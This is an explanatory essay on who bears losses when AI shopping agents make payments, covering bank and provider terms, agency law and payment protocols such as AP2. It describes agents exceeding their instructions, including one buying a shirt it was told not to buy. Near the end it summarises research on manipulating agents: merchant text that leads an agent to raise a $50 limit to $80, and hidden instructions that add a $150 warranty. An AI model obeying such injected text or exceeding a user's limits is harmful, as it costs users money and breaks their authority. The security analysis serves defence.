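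Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes the banks' reasons. JPMorgan warned of thousands of "rogue agents". Bank of America said it would keep its restriction while it worked out who was liable for payments authorized by an AI system, and that a human should approve money leaving an account. These concerns are reasonable, particularly when a bank must cover fraud losses and can't tell a customer's agent from a thief's program.

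The banks also stand to lose money if agents work well, because an agent could automatically move a household's idle cash to an account that pays interest. Albu reports an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. JPMorgan is building its own tool to move customers' cash between accounts. Blocking outside agents protects customers from mistakes, but it also protects the bank's income, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive is behind a block.

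Blocking agents doesn't stop customers from trying to use them. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks found unvetted agents inside customers' accounts, often because customers had typed their usernames and passwords into the agent. This is the worst way to give an agent access, because a password usually lets it do everything the customer can, including wire transfers, while a capped card only allows purchases up to the cap.

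### Terms that put the loss on the customer

In November, Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its online user agreement. If a customer gives an agent their login, Citi will treat whatever the agent does as authorized by the customer. The customer must monitor the agent and is responsible even if it misreads an instruction or exceeds its authority. Citi accepts no duty to investigate, even if the agent acts against the customer's instructions. If the credentials leak from the agent to someone else, Citi will also treat that person's actions as authorized.

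*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that PNC also changed its terms and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning, after JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced comparable policies in October. The banks said they would not reverse payments that automated assistants had started, even if the payments were mistakes. By the end of the month, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America had warned customers that they could be liable for an agent's errors, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

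Under new terms that took effect on November 24, Wells Fargo may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), citing Wired, reports that the bank accepts no duty to check whether an instruction is within the customer's limits, but that the terms make an exception for statutory consumer protections.

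Citi's terms don't apply to AI agents that Citi provides, so a customer could bear a $500 mistake made by another company's agent but keep their ordinary protections if Citi's agent made it. There is a decent argument for this difference, since Citi can test its own software and see its records. Regulation E also supports it, because the commentary frees consumers from liability for wrong or fraudulent transfers by a bank's own employee, and a bank's own agent is closer to an employee than to a customer's friend. But the exemption also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent over a competitor's that might find them a better interest rate.

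Wells Fargo holds customers responsible for what the people they let into their accounts do through the bank's own AI tools. This is understandable, because the customer chose those people. Holding the customer responsible would be much harder to defend if the person gave a correct instruction and the bank's tool carried it out wrongly.

PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for accidents. The Korea Daily quotes him as comparing technology companies to children with a new toy, playing with other people's money. But PNC's terms charge the customer first and leave the customer to recover the loss from the developer.

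### Whether a bank's terms can override the statute

A consumer can't waive rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act by agreement, although a bank may promise more than the act requires. The effect of the new terms therefore depends on who made the payment.

If the customer's agent makes the payment by mistake, as with the espresso machine, Citi's terms change little, because the customer would probably be liable without them. Regulation E already makes customers fully liable for payments by someone they gave access to, even if that person exceeded their permission. A court that treated the agent as a tool would also hold the customer liable.

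If a thief used leaked credentials, Citi's terms probably conflict with the act. The thief had no actual authority, and the customer received no benefit and did not give the thief access. Citi could argue that the customer made the theft possible by sharing the password after a clear warning. But that is an argument about carelessness, which Regulation E does not let a bank use to increase a consumer's liability. Suppose hackers steal passwords from an agent's provider and take $4,000 from a customer who reports it the next morning. The act limits the customer's loss to $50, but Citi's term, read literally, would make it $4,000.

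Citi's drafting makes this worse because it qualifies the customer's responsibility for errors and excess with "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", but omits those words from the sentence on leaked credentials, where the customer needs them most. A court could still apply the act, because its ban on waivers applies regardless of the agreement's wording.

A bank also can't rely on its terms once the customer has told it that the agent's access is over. That notice ends the exception for people given access, and a contract can't add requirements that aren't in the regulation.

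These arguments help only consumers. Citi's agreement also covers sole proprietors and other small businesses, whose business accounts fall outside the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A baker who gives an AI agent the login for the shop's account can't rely on the consumer rule against waivers, and may have to bear the $4,000 loss.

A term that a court wouldn't enforce can still cost people money. Most customers who read that they are responsible for a hacker's transfers will believe it, and some will never ask for a refund. The banks could avoid this by adding one sentence on what the customer doesn't have to pay.

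Bank executives contacted the Federal Reserve, which supervises many banks, about customers using AI agents to move money. The Fed declined to comment, but according to Albu, regulators privately welcomed the October restrictions and thought the law on authorization and liability might need clarifying. By December they had turned to the contracts. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that they were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents were unfair. These positions are compatible, because a bank can have good reason to keep an untested agent out of an account and still have no right to hold the customer liable for a theft.

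### The espresso machine on two cards

If the agent bought the espresso machine with a credit card, the issuer will argue that the owner supplied the card and never withdrew the agent's permission to use it. *Martin* and *Towers* support the issuer, so the owner probably can't treat the charge as unauthorized and owes the $900. The owner has a better chance if they refuse the machine, tell the shop at once, and dispute the charge as one for goods they did not accept. The issuer may still side with the merchant because the merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

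If the card had been a debit card, the $900 would have left the owner's bank account on the day of purchase. Regulation E would make the owner fully liable and would not require the bank to consider a complaint about goods the owner had not accepted. The owner would need the shop to agree to a return, or would have to rely on voluntary protection from a network or provider.

Small changes to the facts produce very different results under American law:

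| What happened | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored the grocery instruction | Owner probably owes $900 | Owner bears $900 |
| The owner refused the machine on delivery | Owner can dispute the charge | No similar right against the bank |
| The owner had already told the bank that the agent was dismissed | Owner owes the bank nothing | Owner can get $900 back |
| A thief stole the card details from the provider and ordered online | Owner owes nothing | Owner bears $50 if the theft is reported within two business days of discovery |

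The owner in the third row isn't protected from a claim by the merchant. A regular supplier that hadn't been told about the dismissal could lose the $900 to the bank and then claim the price from the owner, as the jeweller Summers did from Solomon. The owner should therefore warn regular shops as well as the bank.

If a debit card draws on an account with a low balance, the bank will refuse the $900 purchase, leaving nothing to dispute. For an agent that buys without asking, a credit card with a low limit, or a virtual credit card number capped at $200 a week, gives the owner the same protection and a better right to dispute a purchase afterwards.

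## Who answers when the agent itself cannot be sued

If a housekeeper had bought the $900 espresso machine against orders, whoever bore the loss, the owner or the merchant, could sue the housekeeper to recover it. An AI agent has no money and no legal existence, so neither could recover the loss from the agent.

### Two claims against a human agent

Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement requires agents to act only within their actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. An agent who breaches either duty is liable to the principal for the resulting loss. Even if a housekeeper had authority to buy food, she owes the owner $80 if she throws away the receipt after being told to keep it and so can't return $80 of spoiled food.

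The merchant's claim rests on the warranty of authority, the agent's implied promise that they have permission to make the contract. In the leading case, *Collen v. Wright* (1857), a land agent named Wright agreed to lease Collen a farm for twelve and a half years on behalf of its owner, Gardner. Wright honestly believed he had authority to grant the lease, but he did not. Collen sued Gardner and lost. Wright had died, so Collen then sued his executors. The English court held them liable, and Collen also recovered the cost of suing Gardner.

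Wright was liable even though he honestly believed he had authority, because he had implicitly promised that the authority existed. Section 6.10 of the Restatement adopts the same rule. The merchant can claim what it would have gained from the contract, unless the principal ratifies, the merchant knew that the agent lacked authority, or the agent gave notice that it was making no such promise.

Suppose a human assistant with no authority orders $2,400 of made-to-measure curtains on invoice from a workshop that has never dealt with the owner. The owner refuses the curtains, and the workshop can resell them for only $300. The assistant owes the workshop the remaining $2,100. If an AI agent places the same order, the workshop loses that $2,100 unless a court treats the order as the owner's act or someone else is liable for it.

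According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), nobody can hold an AI agent's wallet responsible under existing American law, so the loss stays with the owner or the merchant. Many household servants couldn't have paid damages either. Claims against land agents, brokers and lawyers were worth more, since they had assets and served many clients. A large AI provider is more like a broker than a servant in both respects.

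### Treating the provider as the agent

If a court treated the provider as the legal agent, both claims would work again. Stern and Greenwood think that a customer could argue for this, and that a court would look at how the customer set up the software and what terms they accepted. A provider that lost the argument would have to follow its agreement with the customer and would owe them a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their interests. The curtain workshop could argue that the provider, by sending an order in the owner's name, had promised that it had the authority to do so.

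Stern and Greenwood suggest that providers who don't want these duties may describe themselves as independent contractors. That label wouldn't settle the question, because an independent contractor can also be an agent. A lawyer in private practice, for instance, is usually both. The provider could also find a company willing to be the customer's legal agent. The payments industry already has a similar role, the "merchant of record", a company that takes on some liability for goods and services another business provides.

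A provider could avoid the warranty of authority by stating on each order that it doesn't guarantee that the customer authorized it. This would at least be honest, and merchants could then contact the customer or refuse the order.

An American court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of personnel software, on the theory that its AI screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, treats the case as an early sign that vendors could be directly liable. The case is less helpful to shoppers whose own agents make mistakes, because the employers who used Workday's tool weren't the ones suing.

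### What providers' terms leave to the user

Providers can try to prevent such claims in their terms. In OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, the section on agents makes users responsible for transactions made on their behalf. Users must give "appropriate purchase guidance", monitor their accounts, and promptly report any errors to their bank or payment provider. OpenAI does not promise in that section to refund an agent's mistakes.

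OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its agents pay without seeing the user's card details. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, reports that OpenAI leaves delivery and returns to merchants and preserves the customer's existing rights to dispute card payments. Those rights don't clearly settle who bears the loss when an agent uses bad judgment in making a valid purchase.

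A user could therefore go back and forth between OpenAI and the bank. OpenAI tells users to take errors to the bank, but a bank with terms like Citi's treats whatever an outside agent does with the customer's login as authorized. The user then has to return to OpenAI, which has already said that the user is responsible.

Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might find a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on users unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. That argument is hard to win, and few people would hire a lawyer to make it in a $900 dispute. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that a contract between a provider and another business doesn't bind consumers, but this hardly helps a consumer who has accepted the provider's terms directly.

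In *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays, and Who Can Prove It?*, FBT Gibbons expects courts to give more weight to who designed the agent's permissions than to a platform's disclaimer. The firm also thinks some platforms may accept liability up to a cap to win users' trust. A $500 cap would cover the extra $60 on the grocery order but leave the owner of an unreturnable espresso machine with a $400 loss.

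### Product liability and negligence

An owner could instead argue that the agent was defectively designed or lacked adequate safeguards, or that the provider failed to warn of the agent's weaknesses. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claims like these, and Florida's attorney general has already used this approach in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

The main obstacle for shoppers is the economic loss rule. American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, and they restrict negligence claims for them too. If an agent buys the wrong valve and it floods the kitchen, the owner has property damage to claim for, but if the agent buys a working espresso machine the owner didn't want, the owner has lost only money. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, but it too covers injury, damaged property and lost data rather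 than bad purchases.

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from blaming the AI for harm done by a system they built, altered or used, according to PYMNTS. That rules out an excuse like the one Air Canada tried for its chatbot. But the law doesn't give the espresso machine's owner a claim, so the owner would still have to show that the provider broke some other duty.

### A duty of loyalty

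Wagman would also place a duty of loyalty on consumer agents, with standards for whose interests they serve and how they disclose paid influence. Financial regulators imposed similar duties on brokers and investment advisers, whose commissions could tempt them to recommend the wrong product. OpenAI is not taking a cut of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet at launch, but it could later.

Wagman imagines a family who ask an agent to plan a vacation for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel forty minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer without checked bags from the airline's own agent. A duty of loyalty would help the family if the hotel had paid the agent's provider for the recommendation, but misreading a date isn't disloyal.

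The usual remedy for disloyalty is also small in a single case. A principal can normally claim a secret commission from an agent without proving any other loss. If the hotel had paid the provider $40, the family could recover that $40, which wouldn't pay for new flights. But commissions on 100,000 such bookings would come to $4 million, and the threat of repaying them all could still deter a provider. The duty of loyalty is therefore worth having, even though it wouldn't cover most honest mistakes.

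### American Express's promise to pay

A card issuer can cover an agent's mistakes without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. American Express announced in April 2026 that it would do this for purchases by registered agents. Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that a customer who asked for green shoes and got a nonrefundable red pair would not have to pay for them.

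American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as a future benefit, with full terms to follow. It would apply under these conditions:

1. The customer uses a US credit card issued by American Express.
2. The agent is registered with the company and uses its developer kit.
3. The agent sends American Express a record of the intended purchase that the customer has authenticated.
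4. The actual purchase differs from that record.
5. The customer has started a return with the merchant, where possible.

American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges directly caused by the error. It may refuse a claim if nobody can verify what the customer wanted, as with a request for the "best" item or a "really nice" one. It excludes fraudulent claims and can change the terms or suspend agents' purchases at any time. Customers keep their ordinary right to dispute charges.

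A record that read "groceries only, at most $200 a week" would support claims for both the espresso machine and the $260 grocery order, though the family would have to try to return the groceries before eating them. Wagman's family could claim for the flights if the record gave the dates. They could claim for the hotel only if they had asked for something measurable, such as a ten-minute walk to the beach.

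The protection also depends on an accurate record. If a customer asks for green shoes, but the agent writes "shoes, any color" and the customer confirms this without noticing the error, a red pair matches the record.

ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use the American Express developer kit. According to *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026), users check the final cart, confirm each purchase, and keep the card's existing protections. A user who approved a cart containing red shoes would struggle to show that they had authorized only green ones. A promise to cover agents' errors is therefore more valuable when the agent buys without the user checking the cart first.

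The promise probably costs American Express little for now, because few people use AI agents to buy things, as Kubinec (2026) reports in Fortune. The company can withdraw it if claims become expensive. Other payment companies have been more cautious. JPMorgan blocks AI agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers have shared their cards with them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Visa plans to keep judging disputes by whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Forestell, a Visa executive quoted by Global News, said this might change for cases where both sides had done their part. Wagman's vacation could be such a case.

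### Insurance and shared funds

Insurance can spread losses that would be large for one household. Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 purchases a month for its users, and one in 500 goes wrong, at an average cost of $60 after returns. The expected loss from those 200 bad purchases is $12,000 a month, or 12 cents for each purchase the system makes. If the mistakes are independent, the monthly number of bad purchases will almost always fall between 160 and 240, so an insurer can set a price with some confidence.

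But mistakes by copies of the same software aren't independent. If a faulty update raises the error rate to one in 20, the copies will make 5,000 mistakes costing $300,000 in total, 25 times what the insurer expected. The insurer would need large reserves, a cap on what it pays, or the right to suspend coverage until the provider fixes the fault.

Who buys the policy also matters. If the provider buys it and the premium depends on the provider's error rate, the provider saves money by making fewer mistakes. It has much less reason to improve if each household buys its own policy. Wagman argues that insurers can price this risk once somebody has decided who bears it. At present, an insurer would have to guess which losses a court would make the provider cover.

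A shared fund could pay when the provider is bankrupt or can't be identified. The state fund that paid the client in *Siener v. Zeff* is an example. A shared fund would cover many agents and wouldn't limit what anyone owed, unlike a digital peculium, which would cap an owner's liability at the money set aside for one agent. Providers could pay for the fund with a small charge on each purchase, but if every provider paid the same charge, the careful ones would subsidize the careless ones.

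### When software exceeds its instructions

In November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports the remark from the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. Such a rule would give owners roughly the same claim they have against a human agent under section 8.09.

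Providers can fairly reply that owners choose the limits. An owner who turns off approvals and stores a card with a $5,000 credit line has taken a risk the provider may have warned them about. But the attorney's proposal covers only software that exceeds its instructions. If the owner said "at most $200" and the agent spent $260, the owner's choice of card didn't cause the mistake. If the owner asked for "the usual toner" and the agent guessed reasonably, the owner should bear the cost of the vague instruction.

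Merchants may also cause the error. A shop that hides instructions for agents to add a $150 warranty shouldn't keep the money just because the provider has promised to reimburse the owner. The provider should repay the owner and then claim the $150 from the shop. It is better placed than the owner to do so because it can spot the same trick in thousands of orders and has enough money at stake to sue.

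A more serious worry is that strict liability, which makes providers liable even when they weren't careless, would lead them to restrict what agents can do. Say a provider earns 50 cents on each purchase and 1% of purchases go wrong. It loses money on any type of purchase where the average mistake costs more than $50. The provider could raise its fee, ask the principal to approve such purchases, or refuse them. Small providers might leave the market.

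Some of this caution would be useful, because an agent should usually ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket. But a frequent traveler might prefer an agent that buys cheap fares immediately and occasionally makes a mistake. The law could let that person accept the risk for a named type of purchase, up to a stated amount, after a clear warning. The choice would have to be separate from the general terms of service, or every provider would make all its users accept the risk for every purchase.

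### Prevention, cost and proof

Wagman would settle in advance who bears the loss, for example by asking who could prevent the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chip cards. Whichever party had not adopted the chip technology became responsible for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave merchants and banks a strong reason to upgrade. The candidates for an AI agent's mistakes compare as follows:

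| Who pays | How they can prevent the error | Whether they can spread the loss | What evidence they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Clear instructions and low limits | No, without insurance | Their memory and what the app displays |
| Merchant | Reading limits and selling honestly | Partly, through prices | The order and the terms of sale |
| Provider | Fixing the software for every user | Yes, through fees | The instruction, the settings and the agent's steps |
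| Card issuer | Registering agents and refusing payments | Yes, through card fees | The payment and any record of intent it receives |
| Insurer or fund | Conditions and higher premiums | Yes, unless many errors come at once | Whatever the others supply |

The provider has the strongest combination of control, money and evidence. FBT Gibbons lists five records that could decide a dispute: the user's instruction, the permissions at the time, the agent's steps, the merchant's terms and the payment authorization. The provider normally holds the first three. PYMNTS points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper allowed.

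The firm predicts that whoever has the best record will control how others see the dispute. That would favor the provider even when its software was at fault, because the owner may only roughly remember what they asked for. The provider should therefore have to produce the instruction. If it can't, the decision-maker should accept the owner's account unless there is good reason to doubt it. Otherwise a provider could improve its chances by deleting its logs. According to Goodwin, Visa already requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it and to verify and authenticate the user's instruction.

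Card issuers are still the best place for a customer to start, because they already handle disputes and can issue refunds without a lawsuit. They could recover the money from the provider when the purchase broke a clear instruction. Suppose the espresso merchant accepts a return but the owner has to pay $45 for shipping. The merchant refunds the $900, the issuer credits the owner $45, and the provider reimburses the issuer. The provider pays only the loss that remains after the return, and it has a reason to prevent similar mistakes.

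An issuer's promise wouldn't help the curtain workshop, which sold on invoice and never dealt with a card company. To recover its $2,100, the workshop would need a direct claim against the provider, like the one Collen had against Wright's estate.

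## Payment protocols for AI agents and the authority they record

American Express plans to cover an agent's mistake only if it has a record of what the customer wanted. Payment protocols are designed to create such a record before the agent buys anything. Google published one of the most detailed, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The current version, 0.2, came out in April 2026, and work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

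As the payments company Eco explains, card payments usually combine two questions that AP2 separates: whether the user authorized the purchase and whether the payment is valid. AP2 deals with the first and leaves the second to the card network, bank or blockchain that moves the money. It records the user's permission in a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user has allowed an AI agent to buy or pay. The signature lets other companies check who signed the mandate and whether anyone has changed it since.

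### Two mandates and five roles

Each purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the same merchant-signed checkout, so nobody can use a payment mandate for groceries to pay for a television.

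AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order, and the merchant fills it. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The user approves mandates on a screen called the trusted surface. One company can take on several roles.

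The trusted surface must not rely on an AI model, and ordinary fixed code must carry out every check. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires this because its developers think nobody can yet reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

### When the user is present

Suppose the owner asks for a kettle and stays by the phone. The purchase then goes as follows:

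1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price.
2. The trusted surface shows the owner the checkout and the card, and the owner approves them, for example with a face scan.
3. The approval creates two closed mandates, which cover that checkout and nothing else.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed. Its processor confirms that the token covers this purchase and takes the payment.
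6. The merchant and the processor issue signed receipts.

A mandate can be signed by the owner or by the agent's provider. The owner signs with a credential from an issuer that merchants already trust. The provider collects the owner's approval on its own screen and then signs the mandate. This second method is easier to set up, but the merchant has to trust that the provider asked the owner. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key where the agent can't use it without the owner's approval, because otherwise the agent could sign its own mandates.

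### When the user is absent

An owner may want the agent to buy something later. The documentation gives the example of two concert tickets, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks the owner wants. The owner then signs open mandates, which contain constraints instead of a finished order. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copies them can't use them.

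When the tickets go on sale, the agent signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them along with the open ones. The merchant checks the constraints on goods and sellers, while the credential provider and any card network check the constraints on the payment. If the merchant can't tell whether an order meets the owner's conditions, as could easily happen with "close to the main stage", it can ask the owner to come back and approve the exact purchase.

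The standard constraints cover most spending limits an owner would want. A budget caps total spending over the life of the mandate, while a repeat limit sets how often the agent may pay and, optionally, how many times. The credential provider is the natural choice to keep the running count for both limits, because it checks each payment before releasing a token.

### A mandate for $200 of groceries

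A spending limit of "at most $200 a week" is awkward to write in AP2. A weekly repeat limit allows one payment a week, so a $120 order on Monday would block a $60 order on Thursday. The owner could instead sign a mandate with a $200 budget that expires after seven days. That would allow both orders, but the owner would have to sign a new mandate every week.

For a household that places one large order a week, a three-month mandate might look like this:

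| Term | What the owner signs | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | One named supermarket | Merchant |
| Payee | The same supermarket | Credential provider and card network |
| Amount | No more than $200 a payment | Credential provider and card network |
| Frequency | One payment a week, 13 in all | Credential provider and card network |
| Budget | $2,400 in total | Credential provider and card network |
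| Card | The owner's stored card only | Credential provider and card network |
| Agent and expiry | This agent's key, for 13 weeks | Everyone who receives a mandate |

Thirteen payments of $200 would come to $2,600, so the budget stops the agent from spending the maximum every week.

The mandate doesn't mention groceries because AP2 has no standard constraint for a category of goods. The mandate can list acceptable products by identifying number, but the cart must then match the listed quantities exactly. An order for forty listed items would fail if the shop ran out of one and the owner had not named a substitute. Developers can define new constraints, such as "food only", but software that doesn't recognize a constraint must treat the order as failing it. This is the safe choice, but it limits a "food only" mandate to shops that have adopted the same definition.

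The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It measures amount limits in cents, and its sample mandate writes $200 as 20000. But another example sets an amount limit of 100.50, and the sample budget is 1000.00, with no unit stated. If one program writes 20000 in cents and another reads it in dollars, a $200 limit becomes $20,000. The documentation also has a general rule that forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the last one. Read literally, this would prevent the second week's shopping, so the repeat limit must be an exception.

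### The first three test purchases

The $180 grocery order meets every condition if it is the only order that week. The credential provider counts it as the first of thirteen payments, reduces the remaining budget to $2,220 and releases a token, and the supermarket sends the food.

The $260 order fails because it is $60 over the amount limit. The credential provider must refuse it, so the supermarket gets no token and has no reason to pack the food. The agent can't split the order into payments of $200 and $60, since the second payment would break the weekly repeat limit. It can still ask the owner to approve the $260 checkout directly.

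Buying the $900 espresso machine would break the limits on seller, payee and amount. But if the named supermarket sold an espresso machine for $190, the agent could buy it instead of that week's food without breaking any limit.

The mandate also protects the owner only if the agent has no other way to pay. The merchant in the test purchase saw only a valid card. If the agent still has that card's number, it can use it at a shop that doesn't use AP2, where nobody will check the mandate. The owner should therefore give the card to the credential provider and keep the number from the agent.

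### Expiry and revocation

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to finish its task. The sample mandate lasts one hour, so thirteen weeks is long by comparison.

AP2 is weaker on revocation. The documentation recommends, but doesn't require, that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates. It doesn't specify how an owner would cancel a mandate through a separate wallet, and its verification rules don't include a check by merchants for cancellation. If an owner dismisses the agent but its mandate still looks valid, the owner may have to pay for its later orders, as the jeweller Solomon had to pay for orders his nephew placed after leaving. Telling the credential provider to stop releasing tokens is safer, because the agent needs one for each purchase.

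### Visa, Mastercard, OpenAI with Stripe, and Coinbase

Visa announced Intelligent Commerce in April 2025. It gives an agent a token in place of the card number and lets Visa compare the agent's payments with the user's instructions. In October 2025 Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, under which an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can distinguish it from a malicious program. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't limit what it can spend.

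Mastercard's Agent Pay also gives registered agents their own tokens. In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, to create a signed record of what the user authorized. An issuer could use this record to check an owner's claim that the agent had ignored a limit.

OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. Once the user approves a purchase, the merchant receives a token that it alone can charge, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry date. If the maximum is the $212 the user approved, the merchant can't add a $15 fee afterwards.

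Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, created x402 for payments between programs. When an agent requests a page or data, the website replies with a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the site then supplies what the agent requested. The signature authorizes only that transfer and doesn't record the owner's instructions, so any overall limit has to come from the wallet. At one cent a page, an agent could spend $200 on 20,000 pages without any single payment looking unusual. AP2 includes a sample that combines x402 payments with AP2 mandates, which could supply the missing limit.

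The companies revise these schemes often, but their basic designs compare as follows:

| Scheme | Limit enforced | Who can read it | How to revoke it | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Amount, budget, frequency, payee and products | Merchant for the goods, payment companies for the money | Through the agent's provider or the wallet, where they allow it | Signed mandates and receipts |
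| Visa | The user's instructions for the agent's token | Visa and the companies it shares them with | Cancel the token | Instructions and payment record |
| Mastercard | Controls on the agent's token | Mastercard and the companies it shares them with | Cancel the token | Payment record and any signed record of intent |
| OpenAI and Stripe | Maximum amount, one merchant, expiry date | Merchant and payment company | Revoke the token before the merchant charges it | Checkout and payment record |
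| x402 | The amount of each transfer, plus any wallet limit | Seller sees the transfer but not the wallet limit | Lock or empty the wallet before the next payment | Blockchain record of the transfer |

Merchants probably can't hold off until one standard wins. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that none will. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports on an effort by the three companies to make their systems work together.

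EMVCo, the technical body that manages chip card standards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorized, information they don't routinely share today. A card issuer could then compare a $260 order with a $200 limit without relying on what the provider reports.

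### Mandates and the rules of agency

An open mandate is very good evidence of actual authority, because the owner approved its terms in advance and nobody can alter them unnoticed. But the owner can withdraw that authority in a later message. If they write, "Skip this week, we're away," that week's order is unauthorized, even though it would still pass every check.

The supermarket could then rely on apparent authority. It would have a stronger case than a merchant who saw only a card number, because the mandate shows that the owner approved this agent, this shop and payments of up to $200. Signed mandates protect merchants as well as owners, because an owner will find it hard to deny authority for an order within the limits.

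A limit that the merchant can read also serves as notice, but AP2 doesn't show the merchant every limit. The checkout mandate, which the merchant receives, lists the permitted products and sellers, but the $200 limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies. The agent must also withhold constraints that aren't relevant to the purchase, to protect the owner's privacy.

The supermarket may therefore not know about the $200 limit. A court might still treat it as knowing what its payment processor knew, since the law often attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal. Whether the seller knows the limit matters little when the credential provider blocks the payment before the food leaves the shop. It would matter more to a business whose suppliers ship on invoice and collect the money later. Such a business should put its price limit where the supplier can read it.

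If an agent has already placed an order over its limit in the owner's name, such as $260 of groceries, the owner ratifies the order by approving it. If the agent asks before ordering, as it is meant to under AP2, the approval is new express authority. Either way, the approval covers only that checkout. The owner also sees the goods and the total before approving, which largely satisfies the rule that a principal must know the material facts.

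### A $50 camera and an $80 mandate

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) analyzes the security of AP2 version 0.2. Earlier researchers had manipulated shopping agents that used version 0.1 and found ways to reuse its mandates. Version 0.2 fixed some of these problems, but the paper identifies 48 threats to it and rates eight as high risk in at least one type of setup. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they built their own test systems and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight.

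In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant's product information includes a claim that the purchase may need extra room at checkout. The part of the agent that should catch such changes now has looser instructions, and it accepts the explanation. The agent then drafts a mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on the payee. The trusted surface shows both terms but describes them as extra room for a $50 purchase, and the user approves. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

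Nobody forged a signature or altered a mandate. AP2's constraints are meant to limit the damage even if an attacker misleads the agent. They did here, since the user lost $30 rather than the card's whole credit line, but the merchant had in effect chosen the limit.

The merchant shouldn't be able to keep the extra $30, because its own misleading information led to the $80 figure. The user would have a harder time recovering the money from an innocent shop. With no restriction on the payee, a hijacked agent could take the same mandate to another seller, who would see a valid signature and have no reason to suspect anything.

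Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, point out when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee, and reject a maximum above the limit the user gave. They would accept information from a merchant as a report of the price, but never as a reason to raise the user's limit. Providers could adopt these measures without waiting for a new version of AP2.

The risk ratings are judgments about severity and don't predict how often attacks would succeed. The threat of misleading information reaching the agent before signing scored 7.2 out of 10, just above the threshold of 7 for a high rating. The camera example is more persuasive than the score because it shows how a user can approve the wrong limit even when the screen displays it.

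### What a valid mandate leaves open

If the camera's owner disputed the charge, the mandate would show that they had authorized up to $80. Their request for a $50 camera would appear only in their conversation with the agent, which the provider probably holds. A fair record would need to include both the original request and the mandate the agent made from it.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer may have accepted a login the user approved weeks earlier, with no way to see that day's instruction.

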